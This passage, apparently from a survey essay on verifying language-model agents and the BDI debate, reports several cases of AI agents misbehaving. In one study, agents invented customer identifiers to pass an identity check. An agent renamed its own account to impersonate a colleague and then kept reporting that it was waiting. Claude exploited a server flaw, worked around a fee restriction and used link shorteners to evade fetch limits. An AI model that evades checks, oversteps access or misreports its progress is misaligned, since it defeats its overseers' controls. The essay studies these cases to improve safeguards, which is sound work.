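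Their example is a robot searching a three-by-three grid for a person under rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will really find the person, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. Someone planning a rescue can judge, without reading the program, whether these assumptions are reasonable.

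### When a language model supplies the input

A checker can treat a language model's reply like a sensor report and assume it could be anything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a system called AgentVerify that does this. AgentVerify places the model inside a finite-state machine and checks properties of the machine, such as whether the agent follows the rules for using a tool.

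In the BDI-led travel agent, for example, the language model supplies only a city and a day. There are too many possible replies to test each one, but the plan rules pass the city and day along without examining them, so one placeholder can stand for every reply. Dennis and colleagues used the same method for the names of the satellite's routes.

With that simplification, a checker could prove that the program never sends a second booking request for a trip until the airline's system has reported that there is no booking. This holds even if the model's reply is nonsense. The user could still get two tickets, since the airline might record the first request just after the agent checks. The proof also doesn't cover whether the agent books the right city. Nor can we prove that the user eventually gets a ticket, because the model might always name a place with no airport. To prove that, we would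 have to assume that the model reads the request correctly, which no one can verify the way an engineer might verify a fuel valve.

Such proofs are most useful when the surrounding code limits the damage a bad reply can do. In an example from Nowaczyk, an agent diagnoses overheating batteries in a fleet of electric vehicles. The model can generate any explanation, but the only commands that affect a vehicle are reversible and have fixed limits. A developer could prove that no reply leads to an irreversible command, even without knowing how often the diagnosis is right.

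Developers can also check the harness without running anything. AgentProof, another system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, extracts a graph of the possible steps from an agent's code. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It works only if the developer has fixed the steps in advance, and many language-model agents choose their steps as they run.

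### When the model writes new rules

If a language model adds plan rules while the agent is running, as in Ciatto and colleagues' procedure, the program is no longer the one the developer verified. A new rule for booking flights might call the booking action twice, which would violate the property about second requests.

The developer could run the checker again after each change. This might be practical for a small program, but not if every check takes 12 hours and a customer is waiting. It would be better to enforce the property outside the plan library, in the code that sends booking requests. The developer has to verify that code only once. But properties that depend on the whole plan, such as the agent booking a hotel after it books a flight, are hard to enforce at a single point.

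It is also useful to know what a set of rules enables an agent to achieve, and Yadav and Sardina propose a logic that can express this. In their example, two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. A player with rules for moving, collecting and depositing has a winning strategy, but without the rules for collecting, its opponent may win. A checker can compare what an agent could achieve using any legal actions with what it can achieve using its own rules. For the delivery robot, this would reveal that it could use the hatch to deliver the parcel but has no rule for doing so. However, the logic covers only plans with a single action, so it would have to be extended to handle most BDI programs.

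### When the model's errors have a probability

A developer can also describe a language model by how often it gives each kind of reply. Dennis and colleagues exported agent programs to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Their example was a robot that hands a person a table leg and must judge from the person's gaze and hand position when to let go. Given how reliable the sensors are and how the person is likely to behave, PRISM could calculate the chance that the robot drops the leg.

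For a language model, developers have to estimate these probabilities from tests. Suppose the travel agent's model reads the date correctly in 300 out of 300 test requests. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. PRISM could calculate how errors add up over a long trip with many dates, but the result would be no more reliable than the 1% estimate. That estimate applies only to the model tested and to requests like those in the test, so developers have to test again whenever they update the model.

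ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues survey, learns probabilities from records of an agent's past runs and uses them to estimate the chance of an upcoming violation while the agent works. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks. Its statistical guarantee concerns the accuracy of the learned model and does not rule out a violation.

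### Checking actions as they happen

A run-time check examines each action just before the agent performs it. It doesn't have to explore every possible run, so it can handle plans that no one foresaw.

The survey reports strong results for two such systems. One of them, AgentSpec, lets developers write rules that block, record or redirect an action. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated robots. Each rule took only milliseconds to check.

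Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening their records. It applies the rules while the model is writing a tool call, so the finished call obeys them. In retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100%. It also raised the share of tasks GPT-5 completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

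Simply blocking actions can work much less well. In another study in the survey, a monitor stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions in customer service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The models tested, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are small, so they may have failed many tasks for other reasons. The comparison with Agent-C still suggests that a check should help the agent find a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one.

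Run-time checks usually can't look far ahead. A monitor might let the travel agent buy a non-refundable flight when every hotel in the city is full, because buying the flight breaks no rule. Albayaydh and Zhao accept a similar limit in their system for negotiating agents, which checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. They chose this check over full model checking because it is fast enough for live use. It made negotiation results less variable for both models they tested.

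Most of these figures come from one study each, in a narrow set of tasks. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, which means further research will probably change the numbers substantially.

### Whether the rule matches what the user meant

Every method in this section checks a formal rule that someone has to write. A language model can translate the rule from ordinary English, but the translation may be grammatically valid and still have the wrong meaning. The best evidence in the survey comes from the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

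These percentages come from GPT-4o, an old model, translating planning problems, so they don't measure how well current models translate safety rules. But a translated rule can still be grammatical and have the wrong meaning. A checker can't detect this error, so it may approve an unsafe program.

Experts can run into the same problem. Besides the "unless" property for the platoon, Kamali and colleagues give a simpler version in which a car that never receives the leader's agreement never changes lane. A car that changed lane five seconds before receiving the agreement would satisfy this version but violate the original requirement. They write several other properties in this weaker form for brevity.

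Some translation tools ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. If a user tells the travel agent not to spend more than 250 euros, the tool could ask whether the limit includes the hotel. This works only if the tool detects the ambiguity. A developer could also use the checker to generate a few runs that the rule allows and a few that it forbids, and show them to the user in plain English. Someone who can't read temporal logic could still see that a car shouldn't change lane before the leader agrees.

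## Do language-model agents need BDI foundations?

Verifying an agent requires a specification of what it should do, and a BDI program also needs someone to write its goals and plans. Researchers disagree about whether this work is worthwhile for language-model agents. Many who study BDI and multi-agent systems think an agent is too hard to control without explicit goals and commitments. The main argument against this view is that agents without them already do a great deal.

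### The case for explicit goals

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, because people have to enter all their knowledge by hand. A language-model agent can produce a decision in any situation, but some of its decisions will be unexpected and harmful. Engineers building a large system need to know what each part will do with a given input, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. In one example, a user asks an agent to book flights for a conference, and it chooses a flight home after the last session. The next time, it chooses one on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale.

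Dignum and Dignum think a bad action is often worse than none. An agent that gets stuck can ask the user, who solves the problem right away. If it makes a bad booking instead, other agents may act on that booking for many steps before anyone notices, and someone then has to work out which of their actions to undo.

Explicit goals also help an agent decide when to stop. An agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris can try every reasonably direct route and then give up, so it never sends the traveller through Rome. A developer could put the same restriction in a prompt, but Dignum and Dignum say, without offering measurements, that language models often handle combinations of numerical limits badly. Models have improved since then. Dignum and Dignum recommend starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for particular jobs within it, as in the BDI-led designs.

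Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Hourglass* that engineers need the concepts of belief and goal. They warn against "eliminativism", the attitude that higher-level concepts become unnecessary once a lower-level mechanism works. Chemical bonds depend on physics, for example, but no chemist would discard the laws of bonding and think only about physics. People who build agents think about goals, plans and consequences, but they control language models through prompts and examples. Ricci and colleagues argue that without concepts to bridge this gap, engineers will struggle to build large systems from simpler parts.

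Ricci and colleagues compare the concepts they want with the Internet Protocol, a narrow layer between many kinds of network and many applications. An email program can use the protocol whether the data travel by cable or radio. A similar layer for agents would carry wishes, plans, constraints, explanations and facts, whatever the underlying technology. They leave open how to build it.

Software enforces the Internet Protocol, whereas molecules follow the laws of bonding without enforcement. Descriptions of a language-model agent's goals and plans are reliable only if code enforces them or tests show that the agent behaves accordingly. Agents often depart from plans they have written, so an engineer can't assume these descriptions are accurate. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) argues that describing language models as agents can mislead people by obscuring the underlying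 computation. For example, an engineer who explains a mistake by saying "the agent believes the door is closed" may never look for the line in the prompt that caused it.

Botti (2025) complains in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the field is reinventing known ideas under new names. IBM, for instance, illustrates "agentic AI" with a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers have studied such arrangements for decades as multi-agent systems. Developers who don't know this work may repeat old mistakes, such as building frameworks whose agents can't easily communicate with those from other frameworks. Agent researchers met that problem in the 1990s and developed standards to deal with it.

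La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many teams of language models lack basic properties of a multi-agent system, including autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Developers train the models to answer users, not to work with each other. The agents also tend to take turns or wait for a central coordinator, so a design may be unable to handle data that arrives while an agent is processing the last batch. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that explicitly modelled or discussed agents working asynchronously, each at its own pace, and cite for comparison a list of more than 1,400 papers on teams of language models.

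These criticisms are better reasons to learn from earlier research than to adopt BDI. Botti presents BDI as one of several agent architectures, alongside simpler reactive ones that follow condition-action rules. La Malfa and colleagues ask for asynchronous frameworks, structured messages and training in cooperation, and a developer could provide all of these without building agents that store intentions.

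### The case that agents manage without them

BDI was available for decades before language models, but most developers never adopted it. Bădică and colleagues write that people often considered agent technology a niche or "exotic" area. Dignum and Dignum accept that their research community failed to communicate its work. Botti mentions a more basic difficulty: classical agents struggled to acquire knowledge and adapt.

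The need to enter knowledge by hand had also limited expert systems, which were most popular in the 1980s and took their rules from human specialists. An early one, MYCIN, could diagnose blood infections at least as well as experts, but such systems failed on questions their rules didn't cover. If entering knowledge by hand was also the main obstacle for BDI, rather than poor publicity, then BDI needs another source of knowledge, most obviously a language model.

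Botti calls a language model's ability to break an arbitrary instruction into steps a leap beyond a BDI agent with a fixed plan library. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows how far this ability has developed. It measures how often an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

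These are general agents without a BDI layer, so BDI is not necessary for long, varied work. The scores don't show whether a BDI layer would help with the projects that agents still fail. They also measure only the finished work, so an agent could score well even if it did something unauthorised along the way.

This progress counts against Lawton and colleagues' claim that language models are inconsistent on long tasks because of their architecture rather than insufficient scale. They argue that a model has no persistent store whose contents it can look up and verify. However, an ordinary harness can supply one. A task list records what the agent still has to do, a plan file records how to do it, and a memory file keeps facts for later. These serve some of the purposes of intentions, plan rules and beliefs, but without formal definitions.

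*ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, suggests that such records help when they cover the whole task. Explicit progress counters seemed to keep agents focused during long, repetitive tasks, but the agents sometimes forgot a final step that had no counter, even when they had read the instructions for it. A Jason agent would still have that step on its intention stack if the programmer had included it in the plan. A more complete task list might also solve the problem.

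Agents may also have less need for elaborate coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that a sufficiently strong model may gain little from working in a team. When a job does need several agents, many developers use a central coordinator and a human-written workflow. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the view that this setup is enough and that most practical jobs don't need an open environment where many kinds of agents meet.

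Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote both that critique and the Jason textbook, is also enthusiastic about the new systems. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, he writes that language models have "given new life to our old dream" of programs cooperating like a team of experts. He says DeepMind's co-Scientist has exactly the structure researchers imagined decades ago. So the early researchers could be right about how to organise agents even if new systems don't need the old software.

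### Ninety per cent per step

One argument for BDI is that small errors ruin long tasks unless some outside structure catches them. The 4% that Lawton and colleagues calculated for 30 steps at 90% accuracy comes from the first of these formulas, where p is the accuracy per step:

```
Chance of completing n steps                    =  pⁿ
Number of steps at which that chance falls to s =  ln(s) / ln(p)
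```

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. At 90% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of success falls to one half after about 7 steps. At 99%, this takes about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A small improvement in an already accurate model therefore makes much longer tasks possible without changing the agent's architecture.

The formulas assume that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If the agent instead immediately catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its chance of getting through each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. The table shows the effect when p is 90%.

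| Errors repaired | Chance of getting through a step | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% |
| 18.74% | 91.9% | 8% |
| 50% | 95% | 21% |
| 80% | 98% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 74% |

The 18.74% comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), which measured how often Qwen3-8B, the model Lawton and colleagues used, recovered from a wrong step on two tests of tool use. The model corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any, so pessimism about this small model seems justified. Most of the agents in *ASIWorld* eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error.

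An agent may also repair an error much later. Suppose it has a 10% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of getting back. Its chance of being on track is about 50% after 30 steps and still about 50% after 300. Now add a 1% chance at every step of a mistake that can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong person. The chance of being on track with no such mistake is 37% after 30 steps and only 2% after 300. On long tasks, a developer therefore has good reason to put the strictest checks on irreversible actions.

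Errors may not be independent either. If nine runs in ten are perfect and the tenth gets every step wrong, accuracy per step is still 90%, but the agent completes 90% of its tasks instead of the 4% expected if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independence a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

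Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Missing information was therefore often not the problem in these runs, though a sample of only failures can't show how often agents recover.

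Better use of that information doesn't require BDI. Wang and colleagues judged that three kinds of check could address most of the errors: an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence, a task contract fixed at the start, and a comparison of the agent's beliefs with its environment. A BDI program could include these checks, but so could an ordinary harness. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's context and environment. After an error, the agent can return to an earlier copy and try again with information from its previous attempts. This raised success rates across several models and harnesses.

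Returning an agent to an earlier state isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

A BDI loop also doesn't guarantee that an agent catches its errors. Lawton and colleagues built theirs partly to do this, but their agent scored 9.4% on the easiest GAIA questions, far below the roughly 30% that early GPT-4 agents had scored. The models differ too much for this to be a fair test of the loop, but the loop clearly didn't make up for a weak model.

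### Explicit goals can still be wrong

Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to make an appointment with someone who turns out to be unavailable. It makes an appointment with someone else instead of trying another day. A goal that names the person would rule this out. But if the programmer writes the goal as "have a meeting on Thursday", a BDI agent could make the same mistake, and its commitment to the goal would make it more persistent. Dignum and Dignum concede that users of either kind of agent get bad results when they forget to specify something.

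Wang and colleagues report a similar case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

An explicit goal might not have prevented this. Suppose the goal were "send the question to an account named Alex Turner" and a planner could use an action for renaming accounts. The planner could satisfy the goal by renaming any account "Alex Turner" and sending it the question. A BDI agent with hand-written plans would probably avoid this, but only because nobody would write a plan for it. Its safety would come from having few plans, which is also why such agents get stuck. Withholding administrator rights would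 have been a simpler protection.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real systems. Its language model Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
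- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. It withheld many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, so outsiders can't determine exactly what would have stopped each action.

Explicit intentions alone would probably have done little about the shortened links. "Read this page" may be an acceptable intention, so a filter that compares new intentions with existing ones would not reject it. The problem is how the agent carried it out, and the fetching tool itself would have to follow the link and check its final destination. An intention record might have helped with the form if it listed permitted actions and required approval for submissions, but code can enforce those permissions without representing an intention.

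Explicit intentions might be more useful for noticing a change of purpose. If an agent's recorded intention changed from "collect public data" to "find a way past the fee", a monitor could stop the agent before it acted. This works only if the agent must record a new intention before acting on it. A model that can call its tools directly could leave the old intention on record and still work around the fee.

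### Where the disagreement lies

People can agree on all this evidence and still disagree about BDI because they want different things from an agent.

The capability case for BDI is weak because agents without it now do work that no BDI program could. Agiollo and Omicini, who share Ricci and colleagues' worry about eliminativism, accept that ignoring mental-state concepts may produce some kinds of agent intelligence faster. They also accept that doing so may be harmless in simple systems with few agents, but they are concerned about engineering larger systems. A BDI layer could still improve a strong agent, but its supporters would have to show this.

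Predictability matters more when mistakes are serious. Suppose a language-model agent attempts every task, completing 90% and doing damage in the other 10%, while a BDI agent completes 60% and safely hands the rest back to the user. If a completed task is worth one point and a damaging mistake loses L points, the language-model agent averages 0.9 − 0.1L points per task and the BDI agent averages 0.6. The language-model agent is better as long as a mistake loses fewer than three points. The same test results could therefore justify choosing the language-model agent to sort holiday photographs and the BDI agent to operate a fuel valve.

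A language-model agent could also improve its average by asking for help when it is unsure, and a BDI agent with a bad rule could do damage. Ordinary code isn't always safe either. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating model, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The harness was more predictable than a language model, but its programmers had apparently not planned for this case.

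Accountability requires a record of what the agent did and, ideally, why. A log of tool calls can show that an agent bought a ticket, however the choice was made. In a BDI program, the intention stack also records the reason, because the interpreter used that stack to select the action. A language model's written explanation may not match what caused its choice. Accountability is therefore the best argument for explicit intentions, provided that code uses them to control the agent.

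A record of an agent's intentions doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. To assign responsibility, Dignum and Dignum look to models of roles, norms and institutions, which are additions to BDI. They also warn that fixed constraints don't capture how norms work, because norms allow exceptions. For example, almost everyone accepts that a driver may break the speed limit to get a woman in labour to hospital. Dignum and Dignum doubt that language models can learn such exceptions from data, because the exceptions are rare and varied. Programmers would have trouble listing them in advance for the same reason.

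Whether a language model or a traditional agent is cheaper depends on how many people need the same agent. Dignum and Dignum estimate that calls to a commercial model can reach a few hundred dollars a month, while a traditional agent costs almost nothing to run. At $300 a month, the model costs $3,600 a year, which would pay for 36 hours of programming at $100 an hour. One person whose tasks keep changing would probably need more programming than that. But if a thousand people need the same fixed task done, their combined annual bill would pay for 36,000 hours, more than enough to write and maintain a good plan library.
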